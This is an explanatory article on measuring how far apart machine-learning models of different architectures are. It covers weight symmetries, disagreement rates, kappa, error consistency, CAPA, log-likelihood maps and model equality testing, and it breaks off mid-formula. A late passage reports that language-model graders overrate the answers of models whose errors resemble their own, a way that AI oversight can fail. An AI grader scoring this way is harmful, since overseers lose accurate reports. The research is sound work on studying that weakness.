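# Measuring the distance between models with different architectures

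## What a distance between two different models can mean

A distance between two machine-learning models is a number that measures how much they differ, usually in what they compute and sometimes in how they compute it. Developers use such distances to see how much an update changed a model. A company that suspects a competitor of copying its model may compute one as evidence, and researchers use them to find out whether two systems fail on the same cases. When two models have the same internal structure, subtracting one set of parameters from the other looks like the obvious method. This subtraction is undefined for models with different structures, so comparing them requires another method.

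### Models as functions

A trained model is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph or the beginning of a sentence, and returns an output, such as the label "cat" or the next word. A neural network computes its function in layers of small units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, applies a fixed "activation function" to the sum, and passes the value on. The network's architecture consists of its layers, their sizes and the connections between them. Training adjusts the weights and biases, and the term "weights" usually covers both.

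A network's architecture does not determine the function it computes. *Measuring Neural Network Similarity* (2026), an opinion article, gives the example of a network with two inputs, two hidden units (units between input and output) and one output, which can compute logical AND, OR or exclusive-or, depending only on its weights. Conversely, convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, and vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and relate the patches to one another, share little structure but can do the same classification work.

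Much of the research on comparing functions concerns classifiers, models that sort inputs into a fixed list of classes. A classifier normally gives every class a score or a probability. The full list of scores is its soft prediction, and the class with the highest score is its hard prediction. Suppose one model gives a photograph 51% for "cat" and 49% for "dog", and another gives it 49% and 51%. Their hard predictions differ, but their soft predictions are nearly the same. If one model had instead given "cat" 99% and the other 51%, they would have agreed on the answer but differed widely in confidence. Photographs that score 51% are close to the decision boundary, the set of inputs where a classifier's answer changes from one class to another. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of such measures, sorts those that compare outputs mainly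 by how much detail they need, from accuracy alone to hard predictions to soft predictions.

The choice of measure also depends on access to the models. Black-box access only allows sending inputs and reading outputs, while white-box access also allows reading the weights and the internal activations, the values that the hidden units take on a given input. Some black-box services return only the hard prediction, which rules out every measure that needs scores.

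Black-box access to a model is enough to build a new one from it. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can have any architecture. Model stealing means building a student from a teacher's weights or outputs without permission. Researchers also call it model extraction when the thief queries the teacher. If the thief distils into a new architecture, the owner cannot point to matching weights as evidence, which is one of the main practical reasons for wanting a distance that ignores architecture.

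### Why subtracting weights fails

We can't subtract the weights of two networks with different architectures, because their lists of weights have different lengths and no rule pairs the entries. Jia et al. (2022) start from this obstacle in *A Zest of LIME*. Subtraction does work when the networks share an architecture, and *A Zest of LIME* also mentions an advantage of comparing weights this way. As one network's weights approach the other's, its predictions approach the other's too.

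The trouble is that the converse is false, and very small networks already show it. Let ReLU(z) be the activation function that returns z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. A network with one input x, two hidden units and no biases computes

f(x) = 2·ReLU(x) + 3·ReLU(−x).

A network with two hidden units computes 2·ReLU(x) + 3·ReLU(−x), so it returns 8 for x = 4 and 12 for x = −4. Listing the incoming weights of the two hidden units, then their outgoing weights, gives (1, −1, 2, 3). Swapping the two units along with their weights gives the formula 3·ReLU(−x) + 2·ReLU(x), which has the same value for every x, but the list becomes (−1, 1, 3, 2). The entries differ by 2, −2, −1 and 1, so the Euclidean distance between the lists is √(4 + 4 + 1 + 1) = √10 ≈ 3.16.

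These two networks are functionally equivalent, which *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) defines as realizing the same input-output mapping over the whole input domain. A sensible distance between their functions would be zero. Weight distance also ranks networks wrongly here. Changing the original list to (1, −1, 0, 3) makes the network return 0 for every positive input, a drastic change in behaviour. Yet the changed network is 2 away from the original, closer than the equivalent network at 3.16.

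Rescaling can also change the list without changing the function. Because ReLU(cx) equals c·ReLU(x) for any positive c, the list (c, −1, 2/c, 3) gives the same function f. With c = 100 it lies about 99 away from the original, and the distance grows without limit as c increases. Rescaling works for activation functions like ReLU but not for smooth ones such as the sigmoid or tanh, whereas reordering works for all of them. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues many more such transformations. Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, have a large family of them. In the attention mechanism, which relates the parts of an input to one another, one can multiply a weight matrix by any invertible matrix and undo the effect in a neighbouring weight matrix.

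Crisostomi (2026) calculates in *Model Merging* that the hidden units of a network with layers of d₁, d₂, … units can be ordered in d₁! × d₂! × … ways without changing the network's function. A single hidden layer of ten units therefore allows 3,628,800 arrangements. Two networks that start training from different random weights will generally settle into different arrangements, and Crisostomi considers this a major reason why separately trained networks look so isolated from each other in weight space. Researchers can remove part of this difference by matching hidden units before they subtract the weights.

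Different architectures add a further twist, since even they can hide the same function. Give the example network a third hidden unit with incoming weight 7 and outgoing weight 0:

f(x) = 2·ReLU(x) + 3·ReLU(−x) + 0·ReLU(7x).

The function has not changed, but the list now has six entries, (1, −1, 7, 2, 3, 0), so the four-entry list cannot be subtracted from it. *Investigating Statistical Inference and Covariate Effects in Shallow Neural Networks* (2023) calls a network "reducible" if a smaller one could replace it without changing the outputs. The simplest case is a unit whose outgoing weight is zero. *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (2023) lists other cases for tanh networks, including a unit whose incoming weights are all zero, which contributes only a constant, and two units with identical incoming weights and biases, which can merge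 into one.

Two models for the same task share their inputs and their possible outputs. As Klabunde and colleagues point out, outputs have fixed meanings. If the third output of one classifier stands for "dog", the third output of another can too, whereas the third hidden units of two networks have no particular relation. It is therefore reasonable for a comparison score to ignore the order of hidden units, but the same score applied to outputs would treat a model that confidently predicts "cat" as equivalent to one that confidently predicts "dog". *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) uses the shared inputs and outputs to compare networks without matching their hidden units. For each input, it defines a matrix whose shape depends only on the inputs and the labels, so one can subtract the matrices of any two feedforward networks (networks in which signals travel only from input to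 output) for the same task.

### What a metric promises, and what most scores deliver

Mathematicians reserve the word metric for a distance d that meets four conditions for all objects a, b and c:

- d(a, a) = 0: everything is at distance zero from itself.
- d(a, b) > 0 whenever a and b are different (positivity).
- d(a, b) = d(b, a) (symmetry).
- d(a, c) ≤ d(a, b) + d(b, c): a detour through b is never shorter than the direct way (the triangle inequality).

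Most scores for comparing models break at least one of these properties. *Measuring Neural Network Similarity* uses the word "measure" instead of "metric" when comparing outputs, to avoid implying properties like the triangle inequality. The word "distance" in this literature often doesn't imply them either.

Positivity is the metric condition that usually fails. The simplest score, disagreement, is the share of inputs on which two models give different hard predictions. Mansouri, Zilles and Ben-David (2026), in *Active learning from positive and unlabeled examples*, call the corresponding probability a "pseudo metric", the standard term for a distance that can be zero between different objects. Disagreement meets the other conditions, since it is clearly symmetric and it satisfies the triangle inequality. If models A and C answer an input differently, model B must differ from at least one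 of them.

A distance of zero can arise in two ways. The swapped networks above have different weights but compute the same function, so zero is the right value for them. But a user can compare models only on a finite set of probe inputs, which are given to both models, and two models that agree on all of these may differ on others. For example, two classifiers could agree on ten thousand holiday photographs and on hardly any X-rays. Klabunde and colleagues warn that high similarity on one input set does not establish similarity in general, because the inputs may be easy, and that inputs unlike the training data tend to amplify differences. I would therefore take a measured distance of zero to mean only that the comparison found no difference on these probe inputs.

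Some popular scores are also asymmetric. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions and is commonly used to train students in distillation, depends on which distribution comes first. For soft predictions of (50%, 50%) and (90%, 10%), it is about 0.51 in one direction and 0.37 in the other. Some researchers divide disagreement by one model's error rate, so the result depends on which model they choose. Asymmetry can be acceptable when the question itself has a direction, such as whether a student was built from a particular teacher or how far a new version has moved from the old one.

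The triangle inequality fails for cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers, and which Jia et al. use in their method. For three arrows at 0°, 45° and 90°, each neighbouring pair is about 0.29 apart, so the distances through the middle arrow add up to about 0.59, but the outer two arrows are 1 apart. Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, looked for such violations among real networks, using an existing score for the similarity of internal activations. In NAS-Bench-101, a public collection of network designs, 10,128 of 100,000 randomly sampled pairs contained at least one violation. Violations hardly matter to someone comparing a single pair of models, but they do matter to anyone sorting many models into families. Williams and colleagues found that repairing the score changed the family trees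 that a clustering algorithm produced.

### Four questions behind the number

A score can satisfy every axiom of a distance and still fail to measure what we want to know. If two image classifiers disagree on 4% of a set of test photographs, for example, whether that is a lot depends on why we are comparing them.

An owner who suspects theft wants to know whether one model was built from the other. For this purpose, a 4% disagreement rate means almost nothing on its own. Two classifiers that are each right on 98% of the inputs can disagree on at most 4% of them, because at least one must be wrong wherever they differ, so accurate models agree on most inputs even if neither was built from the other. The owner has to find out how far apart independent models are, meaning models made without the original's weights or outputs. This comparison works best with probe inputs on which independent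 models tend to differ. The owner can usually read the original's weights but has only black-box access to the suspect.

Someone who maintains a model may want to know how far it has moved from a reference version, perhaps after an update or after "unlearning", which removes the influence of particular training data. In this setting, disagreement is often called "churn". Soft predictions can reveal drift before any answer changes. This is also the only setting where subtracting weights regains some meaning, because hidden units don't need to be matched first if the new version has the same architecture and started from the old version's weights. A large part of Crisostomi's *Model Merging* builds on these differences, known as task vectors. If the new version has a different architecture, only behaviour can be compared.

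A third kind of user wants to know whether two models make the same mistakes, for instance because one is supposed to catch the other's errors. That requires the correct answers as well as the models' outputs. Comparing accuracy is not enough, and *Disagreement-based Active Learning in Online Settings* (2019) strictly distinguishes the difference in error rates from disagreement. Two classifiers that each get 10 of 100 inputs wrong have the same error rate. But they may fail on the same ten inputs, which makes the second model useless as a check, or on entirely different ones, so that each model is right wherever the other is wrong.

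Finally, someone may ask what differs between the models, which no single number can show. The same 2019 paper defines the disagreement region of two classifiers as the set of inputs on which their answers differ, and disagreement as the probability that an input falls in that set. This probability measures the size of the region but doesn't show which inputs it contains. A disagreement of 4% might consist of blurred photographs scattered over all classes, or of every photograph taken at night, and the difference matters a great deal to a user who plans to put the model in a car. With white-box access, one can also look for differences in internal concepts, an approach known as model diffing, although models with similar outputs may well have dissimilar internal activations.

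| Question | Access needed | Correct answers needed? | Kind of measure that suits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was one model built from the other? | Black-box access to the suspect model | Not in general | A distance on well-chosen probe inputs, set against the distances between independent models |
| How far has a model moved from a reference version? | Black-box access to both; white-box access for a weight difference | No | Disagreement or change in soft predictions; weight difference only for a shared architecture and starting point |
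| Do two models make the same mistakes? | Black-box access to both | Yes | Disagreement that takes error rates into account, or a direct comparison of errors |
| What differs between them? | Black-box access for regions of inputs; white-box access for internal concepts | No | A description of the disagreement regions, or model diffing |

Three families of methods can compare models with different architectures, producing either a distance or a map of differences. Prediction-based methods run both models on the same probe inputs and compare the outputs. They take little compute and apply widely, but their results depend on the choice of inputs. Song (2023) argues in *ModelGiF* that a small number of reference points captures only point-wise behaviour and fails at harder tasks such as detecting model extraction. Region-based methods look for whole regions of the input space where the two models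 answer differently. Methods based on local approximations fit a simple linear model to each network's outputs near chosen inputs, then compare the weights of those linear models, which have the same length whatever the networks' architectures.

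## Counting conflicting predictions on a fixed set of inputs

When two models choose from the same list of answers, the simplest comparison is to give them the same inputs and count how often they conflict. The answers may be image classes or the options of a multiple-choice question, and it makes no difference how either model is built. (Models that write free text, or that cut text into different units, need other methods.) The procedure has five steps:

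1. Choose the probe inputs, ideally at random from the kind of input that the comparison is about.
2. Run both models on all of them and record the hard predictions, plus the soft predictions if the models return them.
3. Count the inputs on which the hard predictions differ.
4. Correct for the agreement or disagreement that accuracy and chance would produce anyway.
5. Report the result with its margin of error and a description of the inputs.

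Only the corrections for accuracy require the correct answers.

### The raw count

Suppose classifier A is wrong on 10% of 1,000 probe inputs, classifier B is wrong on 15%, and their answers differ on 120. The disagreement d is the number of conflicts divided by the number of inputs N, here 12%. The usual formula for a 95% margin of error gives

1.96·√(d(1 − d)/N) = 1.96·√(0.12·0.88/1,000) ≈ 0.02,

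so the interval runs from about 10% to 14%. Halving the margin takes four times as many inputs.

This margin covers only random variation in which inputs were sampled. It assumes that the inputs were drawn independently from one source, so a thousand frames from ten videos would provide much less information than a thousand separate photographs. A count of zero would not rule out rare conflicts, since a true rate of 0.3% produces no conflicts in 1,000 inputs about one time in twenty.

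### Correcting for accuracy

The error rates e_A and e_B restrict the disagreement to a range:

|e_A − e_B| ≤ d ≤ min(1, e_A + e_B).

At least one model is wrong wherever the two differ, so their disagreement rate can't exceed the sum of their error rates. It also can't be lower than the difference between their error rates, because inputs on which they give the same answer add equally to both. For A and B, the disagreement rate must be between 5% and 25%.

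Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, corrected for this by dividing the disagreement by one model's error rate. They were comparing ways to produce a second image classifier that differs from a reference network without losing accuracy. Raw disagreement would have favoured inaccurate networks, because a network that makes many errors can differ from the reference on more inputs. For A and B, the corrected disagreement is 0.12/0.10 = 1.2 with A's error rate and 0.12/0.15 = 0.8 with B's.

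Fort and colleagues also derive the disagreement to expect if the two models' errors were independent. With C classes, and wrong answers spread evenly over the wrong classes, it is

e_A(1 − e_B) + e_B(1 − e_A) + e_A·e_B·(C − 2)/(C − 1).

The first two terms cover the inputs that only one model gets wrong, and the last covers those on which both models give different wrong answers. For A and B the sum is 22% with two classes and 23.3% with ten. The observed 12% is about half that, so the models share many errors. In the experiments, even networks that started training from different random weights disagreed less than independent errors would imply.

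A symmetric alternative comes from Klabunde and Lemmerich (2022), in *On the Prediction Instability of Graph Neural Networks*. Their min-max-normalised disagreement locates d within its possible range:

(d − d_min)/(d_max − d_min) = (0.12 − 0.05)/(0.25 − 0.05) = 0.35.

The result lies between 0 and 1. A value of 0 means the models disagree only as much as the difference between their error rates requires, so it implies identical answers only if the error rates are equal. If one model makes no errors, the minimum and maximum possible disagreement are equal, so the value is undefined.

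With two classes, the three numbers determine the whole pattern of errors. Whenever the answers differ, exactly one model is wrong. If the models are both wrong on x inputs, then (100 − x) + (150 − x) = 120, so x = 65:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 815 | 85 |
| A wrong | 35 | 65 |

With two classes, the models err together on 6.5% of the inputs, compared with 0.10 × 0.15 = 1.5% if their errors were independent. With more classes, both can be wrong in different ways, and the same numbers would allow anything from 6.5% to 10%. In the two-class case, the normalised value is the share of the better model's errors that the other model gets right, here 35 out of 100. The relevant sample is therefore A's 100 errors, not the 1,000 inputs, and the margin of error is about ±0.09.

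Normalising can reverse a ranking. Klabunde and Lemmerich trained each type of graph neural network, a model that classifies the nodes of a network, 50 times per dataset from different initial weights. One type was about 69% accurate on its dataset, and its retrained versions disagreed on 7.3% of the nodes. Another was about 92% accurate on a different dataset, and its versions disagreed on 3.8%. After normalisation, the first scores 0.11 and the second 0.20, because much less disagreement was possible for the second type and its versions reached a larger share of it.

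### Correcting for chance

Two models can also agree because both choose some classes often. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960 for comparing human raters, removes this part of the agreement:

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the observed agreement, 1 − d. The expected agreement p_e is the share of inputs that A assigns to a class times the share that B assigns to it, summed over all classes. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than the class frequencies would produce. If A and B each assign half of the inputs to each of two classes, p_e is 0.5 and kappa is (0.88 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.76. If both instead assign 90% of the inputs to the same class, p_e is 0.82 and kappa falls to 0.33, even though the number of conflicts is still 120.

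Kappa ignores the correct answers, so it does nothing about the agreement that comes from both models being right. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann addressed this in 2020 with error consistency, which they designed for comparing image classifiers with people. It uses the same formula as kappa but counts two answers as agreeing if both are right or both are wrong. The expected value then follows from the error rates:

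(1 − e_A)(1 − e_B) + e_A·e_B = 0.78.

Error consistency for A and B is therefore (0.88 − 0.78)/(1 − 0.78) ≈ 0.45. This value and the kappa of 0.76 are calculated from the same 1,000 pairs of answers. Error consistency is more useful for judging whether B would catch A's mistakes, because most of the agreement reflected in the kappa is on correct answers.

Kappa has another problem with multiple-choice questions. It corrects for chance agreement using how often each model picks each option, such as "a" or "b". These labels have no fixed meaning because a test-setter can shuffle the answers from one question to the next, so how often a model picks "a" is not a sensible basis for the correction.

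### Using probabilities as well as answers

All of these scores treat a near-tie and a firm conviction alike. If the models return probabilities, the Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids that. For two soft predictions p and q with average m = (p + q)/2, it is

JSD(p, q) = ½·KL(p‖m) + ½·KL(q‖m),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. One then averages over all inputs. For the earlier pair of models that gave "cat" 51% and 49%, the divergence is only 0.0002, and for the pair that gave it 99% and 51% it is 0.19. The largest possible value is about 0.69 with natural logarithms.

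Comparing both predictions with their average removes the asymmetry of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but the result still depends on accuracy. Two accurate models both put most of their probability on the correct answer, so their divergence is small even if they have nothing else in common.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, wanted a score for language models that corrects for accuracy, distinguishes different wrong answers and uses probabilities. They call it Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA. For each question, one multiplies the two models' probabilities for every option and adds up the products. This gives the chance that two answers drawn at random from the soft predictions would match, and its average over all questions is the observed agreement c_obs. The expected agreement is

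c_exp = p̄_A·p̄_B + (1 − p̄_A)(1 − p̄_B)·r,

where p̄ is the average probability that a model gives to the correct option, and r is the average of 1/(number of options − 1). The factor r reflects the assumption that independent models spread their remaining probability evenly over the wrong options. CAPA is then (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp).

In a small example from the paper, two models answer two questions with two options each. The first model assigns the options probabilities of (90%, 10%) and (80%, 20%), and the second assigns (70%, 30%) and (60%, 40%). The first option is correct for the first question, and the second option is correct for the second. Both models assign the correct option an average probability of 55%, so the expected agreement is 0.505. The observed agreement is 0.61, which gives a CAPA of 0.21. Error consistency would be 1, because both models make the same hard prediction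 on each question.

A drawback of using CAPA as a distance is that a model compared with itself can get the same score as two unrelated models. For example, if a model gives the correct one of two options a probability of 60% on every question, its observed and expected agreement with itself are both 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, so CAPA is 0. Goel and colleagues prove that CAPA always stays below 1 and approaches it only as the models become certain of their answers. A low score can therefore reflect uncertainty instead of difference. Setting the probability of the chosen option to 1 and the others to 0 solves this problem but discards the extra information in the probabilities. With two options, it also turns CAPA into error consistency.

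### Why easy inputs make unrelated models look alike

Two models with independent errors and an accuracy of 90% agree on at least 81% of the inputs, because they are both right that often. At 50% accuracy, this minimum falls to 25%. Almost any two competent models will therefore appear close on easy inputs. Klabunde and colleagues add that a disagreement of 0.05 is low for a difficult task with many classes, but high for an easy two-class task on which both models should be nearly perfect.

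The corrections differ in how well they cope with this. Suppose we add 1,000 inputs to the example that are so easy that both models get all of them right, keeping the two classes balanced. Neither model has changed, but several scores do:

| Score | Original 1,000 inputs | With 1,000 easy inputs added |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 12% | 6% |
| Error-corrected disagreement (A's error rate) | 1.2 | 1.2 |
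| Min-max-normalised disagreement | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Error consistency | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Shared errors, as a multiple of the number expected from independent errors | 4.3 | 8.7 |

The two scores that divide by error rates stay the same, because the easy inputs halve both the disagreement and the error rates. Error consistency rises despite its correction for accuracy, and so does the excess of shared errors. Both are calculated as if independent models were equally likely to err on every input, but real inputs vary in difficulty, and all models err more often on the hard ones. For example, two unrelated models might always be right on an easy half of the inputs and wrong on a random 20% of the hard half. Each would then have an error rate of 10%. They would share errors on 1% of the inputs if difficulty played no role, but they actually share them on 2%. Their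 error consistency is 0.11, although only the difficulty of the inputs connects their errors.

Unfamiliar inputs have the opposite effect. Fort and colleagues took networks trained to recognise ten kinds of animals and vehicles and showed them photographs of house numbers. The summed divergence of five networks from their average prediction was 0.384 when the networks came from separate training runs and 0.153 when they were snapshots from a single run. Separate runs also differed the most on corrupted versions of the familiar images, and the gap between them and other ways of producing a second network was larger than on clean images. Such inputs separate models with different histories well. But none of the ten classes is correct for a house number, so there is no error rate to correct with, and the result has little to do with how the models behave in normal use. Reporting familiar and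 unfamiliar inputs separately is safer than averaging them together.

### How much independently trained models should disagree

Training several independent models and comparing them is the most direct way to find out how far apart they are. In Klabunde and Lemmerich's experiments, retrained graph networks disagreed on 3–4% of the nodes for most datasets and on up to about 10% for two. Accuracy hardly changed between runs, but in the worst case a third of the misclassified nodes received a different label in another run. These networks shared an architecture and training data, so the figures are a baseline for retraining only, not for models from different companies.

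There is also a theoretical limit. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, study models that predict numbers, and define the disagreement D as the average squared difference between two models' predictions. Their argument starts from an identity that holds for any two predictors f₁ and f₂, whatever their architectures:

D(f₁, f₂) = 2·(MSE(f₁) + MSE(f₂) − 2·MSE(f̄)),

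where MSE is the mean squared error and f̄ is the average of the two predictors. If the true value is 10 and the models predict 8 and 14, the squared errors are 4 and 16. The average prediction, 11, has a squared error of 1, and 2·(4 + 16 − 2) = 36 is indeed the square of the difference between 8 and 14. So two models can only be far apart if averaging them would reduce the error a lot.

For neural networks, the next step is to notice that two networks of size n, placed side by side with their outputs averaged, form a network of size 2n. Let R_n be the lowest error that any network of size n can reach. If both models reach it, then the average cannot do better than R_2n, and

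D ≤ 4·(R_n − R_2n).

For example, if doubling the size would lower the error only from 0.050 to 0.045, D is at most 0.02. If we knew only that both models have an error of 0.050, the limit would be 0.20. For networks of different sizes n and m, the same reasoning gives a limit of 2·(R_n + R_m − 2·R_(n+m)).

Eaton and colleagues prove corresponding limits for decision trees that predict numbers and for two ways of combining many models. One of these is stacking, in which a linear regression learns how to weight the predictions of k separately trained models. With stacking, the expected disagreement is at most four times the improvement from doubling k, and they show that no smaller factor works in general. The limits hold even for inaccurate models, so two poor models must also agree if doubling their size would not help.

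Close agreement can therefore be weak evidence of copying even between inaccurate models. However, the theorem assumes that training finds nearly the best network of a given size, which nobody can check for a large model. It also covers numerical predictions rather than hard ones. If there are two classes, and one classifier always gives the first class 51% while another always gives it 49%, their D is only 0.0004, but their hard predictions conflict on every input.

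### Shared errors among language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares language models using their answers on two public leaderboards. The leaderboard of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, provided the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions, most with ten options. HELM, an evaluation project at Stanford, provided those of 71 models to 14,042 questions with four options. For each pair of models, the paper takes the questions that both got wrong and calculates the share on which both chose the same wrong answer.

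On Hugging Face, the average was 42.3%, against 12.7% if the models had picked wrong options at random. On HELM, it was 60%, against 33.3%. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of the pairs on HELM exceeded the random level. That level is easy to exceed, however, because test-setters write some wrong options to be tempting, and two unrelated models may choose the same one. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, although some are closer to the truth than others.

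Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the HELM questions, or roughly 3,100, and gave the same wrong answer on all but about four of these (99.87%). Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two models. The same figure was 97% for two Llama models from Meta, one of which appears to be an extension of the other that can also process images.

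Kim and colleagues fitted a regression over all pairs of models to find what correlates with shared errors. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, with accuracy and size held constant, agreement on errors was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same base architecture. The second figure may partly reflect shared weights, because many models there are adapted from the same few released models. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even across companies and architectures.

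The regressions also show why raw agreement is a poor guide to how models are related. On HELM, company and accuracy together explain 87% of the variation in raw agreement between pairs, but only 61% of the variation in agreement on errors. Raw agreement also depends heavily on the questions. For a pair of models with average accuracy from different companies, it was about 69% on HELM. On Hugging Face, it was about 48% for such a pair if their base architectures also differed. The Hugging Face questions have more answer options, and the models are different too.

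Using CAPA, Goel and colleagues found the same link between accuracy and similar errors. They took 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard, sorted them into five groups by accuracy, and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. CAPA rose with accuracy on both question sets. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which doesn't correct for accuracy, showed no clear trend on the same data. Since uneven difficulty can produce shared errors by itself, they also sorted the questions by how many models got them right. CAPA was about the same at every level, with a slight rise for the hardest questions, so difficulty is unlikely to account for the whole trend. The newest of these models date from late 2024, and the result may not hold for today's much stronger ones. The result is also becoming harder to check on the same questions, because two models with 95% accuracy and independent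 errors would both be wrong on only about 30 of 12,032 questions, too few for a precise comparison.

One of their smaller tests concerns architecture directly. Falcon3 Mamba is a language model that carries a running summary of the text forward instead of using the attention mechanism of a transformer. Goel and colleagues compared it with a transformer from the same developer and with two transformers of similar accuracy from other developers, Llama and Mistral:

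| Pair | CAPA, base versions | CAPA, versions trained to follow instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Falcon Mamba and Llama or Mistral | 0.01–0.02 | 0.06–0.07 |
| Falcon transformer and Llama or Mistral | 0.02–0.04 | 0.16–0.17 |

They suggest that architecture may matter less than training data and later fine-tuning. The base versions fit this reading, as the two Falcon models are closest to each other despite their different designs. The other versions fit it less well, because among them the Falcon transformer is closer to competitors' transformers than to the Falcon Mamba model. The test included only one Mamba model, in two versions, so it can't establish whether architecture matters less.

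Shared errors matter when one language model grades another, because a grader that makes the same mistake as the model it is grading will mark the wrong answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that graders overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the free-text answers of 39 others without access to the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models with which they had a higher CAPA, even after accounting for the graded model's accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

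## Comparing language models by their probabilities and their text

Counting conflicting answers is not a reliable way to measure the distance between language models that write free text. These models produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and different developers split text into tokens differently. One model may treat "unbelievable" as a single token and another as three, so the two don't choose from the same list of options. Most models also draw each token at random according to its probability, so two answers from the same model can conflict. If a model answers a question with "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time, two of its answers will conflict in 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of trials. Answers can also differ in wording but not in meaning, as "Paris" and "The answer is Paris" do.

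One way to avoid these problems is to have both models score the same texts. The other is to collect samples of each model's writing and compare the two sets as a whole, either as strings or after converting each answer into numbers that represent its meaning.

### Scoring the same texts

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a text gives the probability of the whole text, and the logarithm of this product is the log-likelihood. The loss is the negative of the log-likelihood, so it is lower when the model predicts the text better. With natural logarithms, both are measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

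Developers often report loss per token, which is misleading when comparing models that split text into different tokens. Loss per byte is a fair comparison because the length of a text in bytes doesn't depend on the model. Suppose model A splits a 100-byte text into 25 tokens with an average loss of 2.0 nats, and model B splits it into 20 tokens with an average loss of 2.4 nats. A has the lower loss per token, but B predicts the text slightly better, with a total loss of 48 nats (0.48 per byte) against A's 50 (0.50 per byte).

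Two models with the same average loss can still be very different, for instance if one is good at code and poor at French and the other is the reverse. Oyama and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector*, therefore keep the score of each text separate:

1. Compute each model's log-likelihood on the same N texts. The resulting list of N numbers is the model's log-likelihood vector.
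2. Subtract the model's own average from every entry, which leaves only its relative preference for some texts over others.
3. Subtract from each entry the average of all models on that text. This makes the entries easier to interpret but doesn't change the distances.
4. For two models, add up the squared differences between their entries and divide by 2N.

Half the variance of the differences between two models' log-likelihoods on the same texts approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the models, in nats per text. If model A's log-likelihoods on three texts are −50, −60 and −70, and model B's are −48, −63 and −69, the differences are −2, 3 and −1. Their mean is zero, so their variance is the average of their squares, and half of that is (4 + 9 + 1)/6 ≈ 2.3 nats.

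The divergence is defined as an average difference, but the method can discard that average and estimate the divergence from the variance because each model's probabilities add up to 1. Let d be B's log-likelihood minus A's. Over texts drawn from A, the average of e^d is exactly 1. When d is small, e^d ≈ 1 + d + d²/2, so the average of d must be about minus half the average of d². The divergence from A to B is minus the average of d, so it is about half the average of d², or nearly half the variance of d. The variance is the same in both directions, so the estimate is symmetric although the divergence is not.

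The approximation requires both models to be close to the distribution that the texts came from. Oyama and colleagues checked it on all pairs of 287 models that share a tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens). Nobody can sum over all possible texts to get the exact divergence, so they compared the approximation with another estimate and found a correlation of 0.90. A high correlation doesn't show that the scale is right, so the distances are more reliable for ranking pairs of models than as exact divergences.

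The map covers 1,018 models, each scored on 10,000 fragments from the Pile, a public collection of training text. Models of the same type generally lie close together, and models specialised in programming form a compact group. The distance between Meta's Llama 3 8B and a re-uploaded copy of it is 0.000 bits per byte, and the nearest modified version is at 0.010. Training a model to chat can evidently change its text probabilities more than a difference in architecture does. DeepSeek's 7B base model is 0.19 bits per byte from the company's 16B mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its weights for each token, but 0.36 from its own chat version, which has the same architecture.

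The positions also predict a model's average score on six benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.98. This figure may be too favourable, because near-copies of a model can appear in both the data used to fit the prediction and the data used to test it. The map depends on the choice of texts as well. Adding more code would separate the programming models better. Models trained on the Pile had unusually high likelihoods for their benchmark scores, although removing each model's average makes the distances less sensitive to this. (Another method, Model-diff, samples the input space instead of using a fixed set of texts.)

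Each model has to score the texts only once, which took about ten minutes on one graphics processor (GPU) for a model with 7 billion parameters. The 1,018 models form more than half a million pairs, but comparing them requires no further model runs. However, the method needs each model's probabilities for texts that someone else has chosen. Anyone with the weights can compute these, but most commercial services return only the text that the model writes.

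### Comparing samples of text

If a service returns only text, one can still test whether two sets of answers are likely to come from the same distribution. Statisticians call this a two-sample test. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, apply it to endpoints, the addresses at which companies serve particular models. The user compares an endpoint with a trusted reference, such as the published weights run on the user's own computer:

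1. Choose a set of prompts. Gao and colleagues mostly used 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages, which the model had to continue.
2. Sample about ten continuations per prompt from both the reference and the endpoint, using the same settings.
3. For every pair of continuations of the same prompt, count the positions at which they have the same token.
4. Compute how much more alike the continuations are within each source than between the two sources.
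5. Mix the continuations, split them at random into two new groups and repeat the calculation, for example 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a value as large as the original one, conclude that the distributions differ.

The fourth step computes the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. With k(y, z) as the similarity of two answers, it is

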